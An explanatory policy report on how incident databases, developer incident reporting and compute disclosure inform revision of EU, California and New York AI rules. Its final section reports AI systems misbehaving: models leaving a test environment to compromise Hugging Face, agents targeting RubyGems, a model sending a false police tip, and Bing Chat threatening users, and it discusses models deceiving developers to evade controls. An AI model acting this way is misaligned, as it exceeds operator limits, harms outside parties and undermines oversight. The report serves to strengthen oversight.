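# Incident reporting, disclosure and compute reporting for adaptive AI regulation

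## What regulators need to know to revise AI rules

Adaptive regulation means writing rules in the expectation of changing them as evidence comes in. Artificial intelligence changes faster than most legislatures act, and several governments have passed AI laws that set dates and procedures for their own revision. Those revisions need evidence, so governments have begun to collect records of incidents, developers' reports of the most serious ones, and disclosures about safety practices and computing power. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. Some definitions also include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

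### The adaptive management cycle

The idea comes from ecology, where it is called adaptive management. Its founding works are *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), edited by C. S. Holling, and Carl Walters's *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). Managers state a goal and a rough model of how the system works, including the parts they are unsure of. They act, monitor what happens, and compare the result with the model's predictions. Then they adjust the model and the policy and repeat the process. Both books offered this method as an alternative to the habit of studying a forest or fishery exhaustively, fixing a policy and then leaving it alone. The method has since spread to drug warnings and financial regulation, according to *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, an article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*.

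Managers can learn passively, by watching the results of one policy, or actively, by deliberately varying the policy to compare results. Duck hunting in the United States shows the difference, and Holly Doremus's *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* (2011) uses it as a rare success story. The US Fish and Wildlife Service wants a harvest that the duck population can sustain. It did not know whether hunters mostly shoot birds that would have died anyway or add to natural deaths, or how much breeding declines as ducks become more crowded. Two possible answers to each question make four models. A passive learner sets the season that looks best and checks which model best predicted the next duck count. An active learner allows a very large harvest in some years and a very small one in others, because the models' predictions differ most at the extremes. Researchers showed in 1996 that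 deliberate variation would speed up learning, but the most informative harvest was also the most extreme. Later work on mallards suggested that experiments added little to ordinary observation.

The AI reporting laws let regulators learn passively, by observing what happens under the current rules, but allow very little active learning, in which regulators vary the rules and compare the results. Each law places the same duties on every company in a category, so officials cannot require outside audits of half the developers and compare them with the other half. The EU's regulatory sandboxes come closest to an exception. In them, national authorities supervise tests of individual systems and may also learn something about the rules.

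Regulators can learn only a little by comparing jurisdictions. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the California law covers roughly five to eight companies, and predicts that they will keep the same safety practices in every state. With so few companies, even a regulator with full power to experiment would struggle to tell a rule's effect from chance. Regulators therefore have to learn mostly from detailed accounts of single cases.

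### When monitoring is worth its cost

Doremus, a law professor at Berkeley, thought that policymakers had become too fond of adaptive management and were adopting it without asking whether they could learn anything useful. Doremus sets three conditions for using it: a gap in knowledge that matters to a choice, a realistic prospect of filling that gap in time, and room to change the decision afterwards. Even then, the benefit has to justify the extra modelling, monitoring and argument.

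Monitoring is valuable only if it can change a decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that some use of AI is dangerous. Regulating it costs 10 units, and leaving a dangerous use unregulated costs 50. With no further information they should regulate, because 10 is less than the expected harm of 15 from not regulating. If monitoring could reveal beforehand whether the use was dangerous, they would regulate only in that case, at an expected cost of 3. The monitoring is then worth up to 7 units. If they have no legal power to change the rule, or would make the same choice whatever the data showed, it is worth nothing. Doremus cites a similar case in fisheries, where sometimes one policy does well whichever model is correct, so better information brings only minor gains.

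Having enough time is the condition that ecologists most often fail to meet. Scientists working on the Chesapeake Bay expected to need at least nine years to see how changes in farming affected the water. AI regulators face a similar problem because the models they study keep being replaced. If they need two years of incident reports to judge a group of models, few people may still be using those models by the time they finish.

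### The three laws

The EU AI Act is a 2024 regulation that bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, and places duties on providers of general-purpose models. It covers any company that puts such systems or models on the EU market, wherever it is based. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 and August 2028.

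California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires frontier developers to disclose safety information and report critical safety incidents. It defines frontier developers as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

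New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, places similar disclosure and reporting duties on frontier developers. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The decisions that the data must serve

Under Doremus's test, people designing a reporting system should start from the decisions that someone has the power to make. The main decisions for the EU and California are as follows.

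| Decision | Clause | Who decides | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a use to the high-risk list, or modify an entry | AI Act, Article 7(1) and (2) | European Commission, by delegated act | Whether the risk at least equals that of uses already on the list |
| Remove a use from the list | AI Act, Article 7(3) | European Commission, by delegated act | Whether the use still poses a high risk, and whether removal would lower protection |
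| Change the 10^25 compute threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Act, Article 51(3) | European Commission, by delegated act | How capable models now are for a given amount of training compute |
| Add or change a ban | AI Act, Article 5, after a yearly review under Article 112(1) | Parliament and Council, by legislation | Which harmful practices escape existing EU law |
| Open new areas of high-risk use, or change how supervision works | AI Act, Article 112(2), by August 2028 and every four years after | Parliament and Council, by legislation | Where harm occurs outside the eight existing areas, and how well authorities are coping |
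| Redefine "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" | California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.14 | State Legislature, on yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Whether the definitions still pick out the leading models and companies |

The Commission adopts delegated acts itself, and they stand unless Parliament or the Council objects. That makes the first three rows the quickest to act on, and data bearing on them the most valuable. To add a high-risk use, officials need a "demonstrable and comparable risk", according to the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Novelty and public concern are not enough. A count of incidents alone cannot establish such a risk, because a use with many incidents may just be a common one. Article 7 therefore lists the extent of use among the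 criteria.

The European Commission's *Article 112* requires a yearly review of the bans and the high-risk list, and a review of the whole regulation by August 2029 and every four years after that. It also requires national authorities to give the Commission information on request.

The Commission had little evidence to draw on for its May 2026 report, the first of the yearly reviews. Officials consulted Member States, ran a public consultation and analysed incident databases. Most Member States at the relevant meeting saw no need to amend the bans, noting that there was "little concrete data or analysis available to justify a revision". They thought any change to the high-risk list was premature, since the rules did not yet apply.

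Those answers dated from May and June 2025, so they were about a year old when published. Two months later the list of bans grew from eight to ten anyway, through an ordinary amending law. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to that law, notes that the law also delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for regulated products. The delay postpones the experience that the Member States said they were waiting for, and they may well give the same answer in the next yearly reviews.

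California gives its agency less power. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. An earlier draft of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power to adjust the law's scope. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators replaced that power with an advisory report to meet opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology must deliver the first report by 1 January 2027.

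The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the report on definitions must consider: thresholds in other laws, stakeholders' views, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are sensible criteria for whether a definition is workable, but they don't address whether it covers the models that cause trouble. Only a general duty to "assess recent evidence" brings that into the report. The state's first public summary of incident reports is due the same day, so the first advice to the Legislature on definitions will probably not draw on it.

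The yearly advice also leaves out the definition of a "critical safety incident". Doremus would keep a policy's goals out of the learning cycle because they are political choices, but would have experts regularly re-examine its metrics. The definition of a reportable incident is at least partly a metric. If it misses important events, there is no scheduled time for anyone to point that out.

### The argument that regulators lack data

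The case for compulsory reporting starts from the claim that regulators lack the facts they need to revise AI rules. The case has three premises, some better supported than others.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what only a developer is well placed to know: current and planned training runs, safety test results, how people are using a model, and incidents and near misses. The earlier *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) also says that governments lacked detailed and timely information, but argues that much of it was already public, in papers, benchmarks and open code, and that no government was systematically putting it together. The paper expressly does not ask for access to companies' internal information beyond what a normal customer could get.

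The premise has grown stronger since then because developers now publish more selectively. It is strongest for events inside a company that no customer would see, such as a model evading controls before release.

*Developers have weak reasons to report.* Kolt and colleagues write that a report may expose trade secrets, damage a reputation or invite a lawsuit, and that a company that reports alone takes risks its competitors avoid. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or did the research there, so this is partly an insider account. Kolt and colleagues add that a legal duty to disclose test results may discourage companies from running rigorous tests.

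Still, many developers have published safety frameworks, and their own reports on new models have included unflattering findings about weapons-related capabilities. Companies' incentive to withhold information looks strongest for incidents and near misses, which bring them no credit, and weakest for capabilities, which they have commercial reasons to advertise.

*Rules made without these facts will be wrong or late.* Whittlestone and Clark predicted that governments would keep being surprised by new systems and would respond with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Kolt and colleagues give the example of the early drafts of the EU AI Act, which did not address foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots).

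The example supports their argument less than it seems to. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a public paper almost a year before the Commission published its first draft in April 2021. The main obstacle was that officials had not taken in public information, rather than secrecy, which is closer to what Whittlestone and Clark were complaining about. The argument therefore also has to assume that someone in government can interpret the data once they arrive. Kolt and colleagues accept this and count weak institutional capacity among the obstacles to their own scheme.

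*The Closing Window* (2026) gives a more alarming example of information reaching regulators too late. It warns that if officials have no visibility into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before they know it exists. The paper calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. Yearly reviews would not help in that scenario, since regulators would need the data before release.

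### Whether to wait for evidence

Lawmakers have to decide what to do before better evidence arrives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by 96 experts. If governments act early, on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. Newsom commissioned the California report around the time he vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 follows its advice to pass laws that generate evidence.

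Some of that evidence has since come in. *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that models have now exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The report argues that the dilemma remains because the technology keeps changing.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that insists on proof before it acts may never get it, because the companies it would regulate control much of the evidence. Its example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in early 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also routinely advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, in case a court later reads the memo. The evidence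 that does exist leans towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. A record of past success can hide other risks, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns for delay. The comparison shows that demands for evidence can be used to stall, but not that they are being used that way here. Bommasani and colleagues use the same histories but explicitly decline to attribute the same motives to AI companies. The two groups' views are not very different. One of Casper and colleagues' main targets is a 2024 article in which seventeen researchers called for strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy. Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and at least three more of the seventeen later worked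 on the California report.

Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label requirement is process. Casper and colleagues concede that poor understanding of AI risks can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is the reason to adopt process rules that require incident reports, risk assessments and records of computing power. On this view, a government can justify reporting duties before it has evidence of the risks. They surveyed seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that only the EU had enacted a duty to report incidents, and that none fully required developers to document their use of computing power.

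Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible", some unnecessary paperwork for a few companies. This seems broadly right, but it understates the burden of reporting. Industry groups fought SB 53 hard enough to remove its independent audits and raise its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, presumably in part because they feared further regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that if disclosed information later persuades lawmakers to go further, evidence-based policy is working as intended.

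Delay can also return after a reporting law has passed. Doremus warns that adaptive management can give agencies an excuse to put off politically controversial limits, because they can always wait for another round of monitoring. The AI laws do little to prevent this. The Commission may amend the high-risk list, but no particular finding obliges it to, and California's Legislature can decline to act on the Department of Technology's advice. Doremus would make managers write down at the start what they expect to learn and how it would change their decisions. For the compute threshold, that would mean stating now, before any company has reported a figure, which results would raise or lower it.

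## Building and reading public incident databases

Databases compiled from the news are still the main public record of AI incidents. European Commission officials used incident databases in their first yearly review. The two best-known databases are the AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Volunteers and editors build the AIID by hand, while the OECD relies on software.

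### How a record is made

The AIID began as a spreadsheet in 2018. McGregor (2026) explains in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that the founders chose the word "incident" because "accident" and "failure" would have left out intended harms, and "hazard" does not describe an event. Anyone may submit a source. Most people send news articles, and some send court filings, academic papers or social media posts.

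Editors of the AI Incident Database first save a source as a "report", then look for an existing incident that it describes. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to attach later articles, lawsuits and regulators' findings to the original incident. For example, after a warehouse robot in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, one news report led with the 24 Amazon workers put in hospital and another with the 54 people who needed treatment, but both reports belong to the same incident. Editors were still doing this matching by hand in 2025, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool that ranks the most likely matches for an editor to check.

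If a report matches no existing incident, the editor decides whether to open a new one. A new incident requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. Editors exclude cases where the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They do not investigate the claims themselves, so many titles contain "allegedly" or "reportedly".

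OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor builds its records from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the majority label. Another model writes a summary from three articles and compares it with the ten most similar records to decide whether the event is already recorded. The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events.

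### Near misses and hazards

AIID editors count a near miss as an incident. The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for anything that could plausibly lead to harm, a broader category that includes near misses. In September 2026, the OECD's listing included a study in which AI agents in a simulation developed their own shorthand. AIID editors would probably have left that study out or filed it as an "issue", their term for a potential harm that has not yet happened.

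The editors created the "issues" category because they had a growing backlog of reports that described a danger but no event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, a 2022 paper from the Responsible AI Collaborative, gives the example of at least nine reports about Israeli forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. Without a second category, the editors would have had to stretch the definition of an incident or reject the reports.

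The AIID also defines near misses narrowly. It counts a case where a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not one where the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked as designed. This rule excludes many uneventful shutdowns, but it also means the AIID can't show how often a safeguard is the only thing preventing an injury. Someone designing a database for regulators might well want to record those cases separately.

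| | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of material | Public submissions, mostly news | Automated news feed |
| Who decides what goes in | Human editors | Language models |
| Actual harm | Incident | Incident |
| Harm avoided by outside intervention | Incident | Hazard |
| Danger without a harmful event | Issue, or excluded | Often a hazard |
| Count in spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
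| Latest count in 2026 | About 1,600 incidents (end of July) | About 17,048 incidents and hazards (mid-September) |

### Why the counts differ

The spring figures come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The later AIID figure is approximate and is based on *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which reports 148 new incident numbers from May to July, ending with 1618. The later OECD figure comes from the OECD's live listing, which combines incidents and hazards.

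Even without the hazards, the OECD had more than six times as many incidents as the AIID in spring 2026. The AIID defines an incident more broadly, so definitions can't explain the gap. One reason for it is that the OECD's software scans the world's news every day, while the AIID depends on submissions, 84% of which had come from just 123 named contributors. The OECD total is also inflated, because its four-day window can split one incident into several and its models let through trend stories that describe no particular event.

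In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, screened the OECD records for actual harm and removed duplicates. After this cleaning, the hand-built AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 incidents, and the OECD monitor added 6,129 that neither of them had.

A larger database can still have fewer individual cases on a narrow topic. Mengesha and colleagues searched for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD database, which is larger than the AIID, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and trend stories. The AIID had 12 matches, six of which were individual cases.

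### Choices for a database builder

If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to a thousand people, a database could record one incident or a thousand. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists how to count such cases among its unsettled questions. Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) may mark a repeat of a known failure as a "variant" if the system, cause and harm are all similar. They can record a coordinated campaign as one incident and also create a separate record for a single event within it.

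The choice of what to count can greatly change a trend. In the self-harm search, AIID matches rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. But two of the 2025 entries covered large numbers of people, so the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. The increase was sixfold when counted by entries and at least five-thousandfold when counted by instances. It seems safest to keep one record per event and put the number of people affected in a separate field, so that users can count either way.

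Taxonomies of AI incidents differ in whether they classify by cause or by harm. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy sorts incidents by what the system was for, what technology it used and how it failed. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, sorts them by harm, such as injury or financial loss. The MIT AI Risk Repository has one scheme of each kind. The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts all of these, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

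Sidhu and colleagues think that several taxonomies can usefully coexist, but that conflicting definitions cause trouble because legal duties depend on them. They also point out that categories based on technology go out of date. Most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

A regulator working from news reports is better off starting with harm than with cause. A decision about the EU's high-risk list depends on who is being hurt and in what setting, and the press usually reports both but seldom reports causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that explaining a failure by an AI agent requires activity logs, system documentation and sometimes the model's written reasoning, none of which public databases normally hold. Editors can still record a suspected cause if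 they mark how sure they are. The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme does this by labelling each entry "known" or "potential".

*Which fields to require.* Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out a shared format that the OECD hopes countries will adopt. They collected 88 possible fields from four existing schemes. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 others that they thought essential, for a total of 29. Only seven are mandatory:

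- title
- description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

A short list of compulsory fields makes it easier for members of the public to report incidents. But the date, the country, the name of the system, the company behind it and the number of people harmed are all optional. A database with only the compulsory fields filled in could not show whether incidents were rising or which product was involved. Perset and colleagues allow others to make more fields compulsory, and a regulator should start with the date and the name of the system. Reporters could mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, a simple way to handle gaps that Sidhu and colleagues mention. The optional field for breadth of deployment, which ranges from a pilot project to use across several countries, should also be compulsory because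 it is the only one that provides any information about exposure.

### Why a rising count is not a rising risk

The number of records in an incident database is roughly the amount of AI use (exposure) multiplied by the rate of harm per unit of use and by the share of harmful events that someone notices and records. Only the rate of harm measures how dangerous the technology is, and it can't be calculated from the number of records alone.

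An incident database can grow faster because incidents get more attention. Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen every year (these numbers are invented). If journalists and volunteers pick up 10% of them in the first year and 20% in the second, the database gains 100 records and then 200, even though the number of harmful events hasn't changed.

*Illustration 2: more use (invented record counts).* Suppose records about a chatbot rise from 300 to 450 in a year while its weekly users grow from 800 million to 1.2 billion. Both years have 0.375 records per million weekly users. More people may have been hurt, which matters in itself, but each user faces the same risk as before.

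Dividing incident counts by the volume of AI news does not solve the problem. The OECD notes on its listing that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the share could fall merely because journalists are writing more about AI investment. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the records into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which measures media attention.

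### Two attempts at a remedy

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately. An analyst begins with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per use are both rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per use is rising, and "receding" if neither is rising. If the data can't support an answer, the analyst calls the question "unclassifiable".

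Mengesha and colleagues tested the method on US chatbot conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had published the share of its weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning, and how often its models respond badly to them. The researchers combined these figures with estimates of total chatbot use. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024, of which 2.4 million had a bad response, and about 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million had one. The share with a bad response therefore fell from 60% to about a third, and the verdict was "mitigating". When they allowed for error in the estimates, the probability was 59% for "mitigating", 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

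That result is shaky. The calculation multiplies exposure by the share of bad responses, so the whole improvement comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues assume hold for every other chatbot. The incident databases supplied only a minimum for the harm estimate, which was far too low to affect the answer. The method also worked poorly for deliberate misuse. It could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't report how often they try.

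In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow from how health agencies track epidemics. They define six phases, which start with no evidence of a harm, include rapid expansion, and end with the harm rare and under control. Their software corrects incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention, then assigns a phase to each month.

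The AIID can be checked against official records for self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them to report their mileage and to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with AIID incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The two monthly series were barely related, with a correlation of 0.12 (1 would be a perfect match). Their phases agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AIID, since California counts minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. Still, the AIID gave almost no indication of when collisions rose or fell.

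Abraham and colleagues conclude that software should inform a panel of experts, who would declare the phase themselves. As a demonstration, they read the AIID reports and picked out the arrival of the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise in California and Cruise's later withdrawal. Their reading is plausible, but they already knew the history and did not convene an independent panel. They also report that incidents per mile were falling, though the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

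Their second test covered 296 deepfake incidents. The corrected risk estimate jumped in March 2022 and stayed high, whereas the raw count did not surge until 2023. There was no official record to check this against. They measured exposure by the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked popular deepfake tools, which is at best a rough guide to how many people use them.

Both methods depend on exposure data that news reports do not contain. In the two strongest cases, the data came from a state reporting law and from a company's decision to publish.

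### What the databases catch and what they miss

Public databases are most useful for finding new kinds of failure. One well-documented case shows that a failure can happen, even if many others go unrecorded. The AIID guide mentions an attacker who got a customer support chatbot to hand over control of an account, and an emergency bankruptcy motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated errors. A regulator can ask whether existing rules cover such a case without knowing how common it is. For this purpose, officials should read new records individually and pay little attention to the totals.

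Researchers can also use the databases to find gaps in what companies disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risk warnings the companies involved filed with the US securities regulator. In half the cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing.

An event inside a company, such as a model getting out of its test environment, reaches these databases only if someone makes it public. Companies seldom do. In the same 1,901 cases, they reported the incident itself in their filings 33 times.

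Slow and diffuse harms are also easy to miss. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps before a harm appears in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it on, and then the database has to pick it up and accept it. If half of the remaining events got through each step, fewer than 2 in 100 would reach the database. Their example of a likely omission is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single applicant can see the pattern or afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. For harms like this, they recommend population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. A lack of records from a country with little press coverage of AI is therefore not evidence that its people are safe.

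## Requiring developers to report serious incidents

Public databases miss events that only the developer knows about, so laws in the EU, California and New York require developers to report the worst ones to a government office. Each law has to specify what triggers a report, when the deadline starts, who receives the report, how much the public sees and who investigates.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). OpenAI told the public and notified the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. California officials said the incident did not meet their threshold for mandatory reporting.

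| | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 with the Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
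| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Public output | None required | None required | Yearly anonymised summary from January 2027 | Yearly report |
| Outside investigation | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Start | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 in practice | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

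The Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI signed it in 2025. The Code's five-day reporting limit is for serious cybersecurity breaches.

### What triggers a report

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have widely criticised these terms as vague or undefined.

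California's definition is narrower. A breach of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law limits that term to dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Even if no one is injured, an incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

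Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, which is probably why SB 53 didn't cover it. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Newsom for choosing that bill over the broader SB 1047. The vetoed bill would have covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The Hugging Face incident would have been much more likely to meet that test.

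New York's RAISE Act will not close the gap. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the act and a similar Illinois law, both starting in 2027, shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition of a reportable incident. No AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition, according to the paper.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU reporting duty covers the Hugging Face incident. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably leaves it out, because it caused none of the listed harms. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI had to report the incident, but warn that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

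A similar event might not have to be reported, for at least two reasons. The intruding model might do too little damage to count as serious harm to property. Or the company might rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers say this exemption puts testing outside the Act, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The exemption matters most for models that escape before release, when regulators have the fewest other sources of information.

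OpenAI already seems to read the duty narrowly. In September 2026, independent researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the company had not filed a formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim of attempted exploitation.

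US federal agencies have written a definition that fits these events much better. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator. The definition requires neither injury nor an outside victim. The Hugging Face incident clearly qualifies, because OpenAI had set its models a task inside a test environment and they acted outside it. If an attacker had tricked the models into doing the same thing, the agencies would not treat it as primarily a control incident, because they count an attacker's orders as instructions.

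This trigger is more useful to a regulator trying to learn how controls fail. The harm-based definitions apply only after damage occurs, and whether an escaped agent does damage depends partly on luck.

### Whether Article 73 applies yet

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, which covers incident reporting. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing before the Digital Omnibus passed, listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties that the Omnibus would delay. Both are right in a sense. The Omnibus postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains, and Article 73 is in another chapter. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the postponed sections contain the rules that decide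 which systems are high-risk.

The Omnibus therefore seems to delay Article 73 in practice. Providers will probably owe their first reports only when the high-risk requirements begin, in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The number of reports may also grow slowly after that. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems already on the market by December 2027 must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later.

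The Commission's guidance is also unfinished. Article 73 required it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, according to its notice, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. It does not appear to have adopted a final version. The draft covers only high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission has published a separate reporting template, and the Omnibus did not delay the reporting duty.

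### Deadlines run from discovery

The reporting period usually starts when the system's provider learns of the incident. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, it can also start, where applicable, when the deployer (the organisation using the system) learns of it. A hospital that learns of an incident could therefore start the reporting period for the provider of its AI system. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

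None of these deadlines limits the time before discovery. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Police criticised a delay of roughly two months. Yet Anthropic would probably have met a 15-day deadline, because nearly all of the delay came before anyone at the company noticed. A 72-hour limit would have shortened the wait by 12 days at most. (The event would not have triggered a California report anyway, since nobody was hurt.)

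To shorten the delay between an incident and its discovery, a law has to require monitoring. The federal practices call for companies to watch for unexpected activity, check that their monitors work, and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel would help in cases like RubyGems, where outsiders found the activity. Regulators could also require each report to give the dates when the incident began and when the company discovered and reported it. California's law requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident, but it doesn't require the date of discovery. With both dates, officials could see how long detection takes and whether it is improving.

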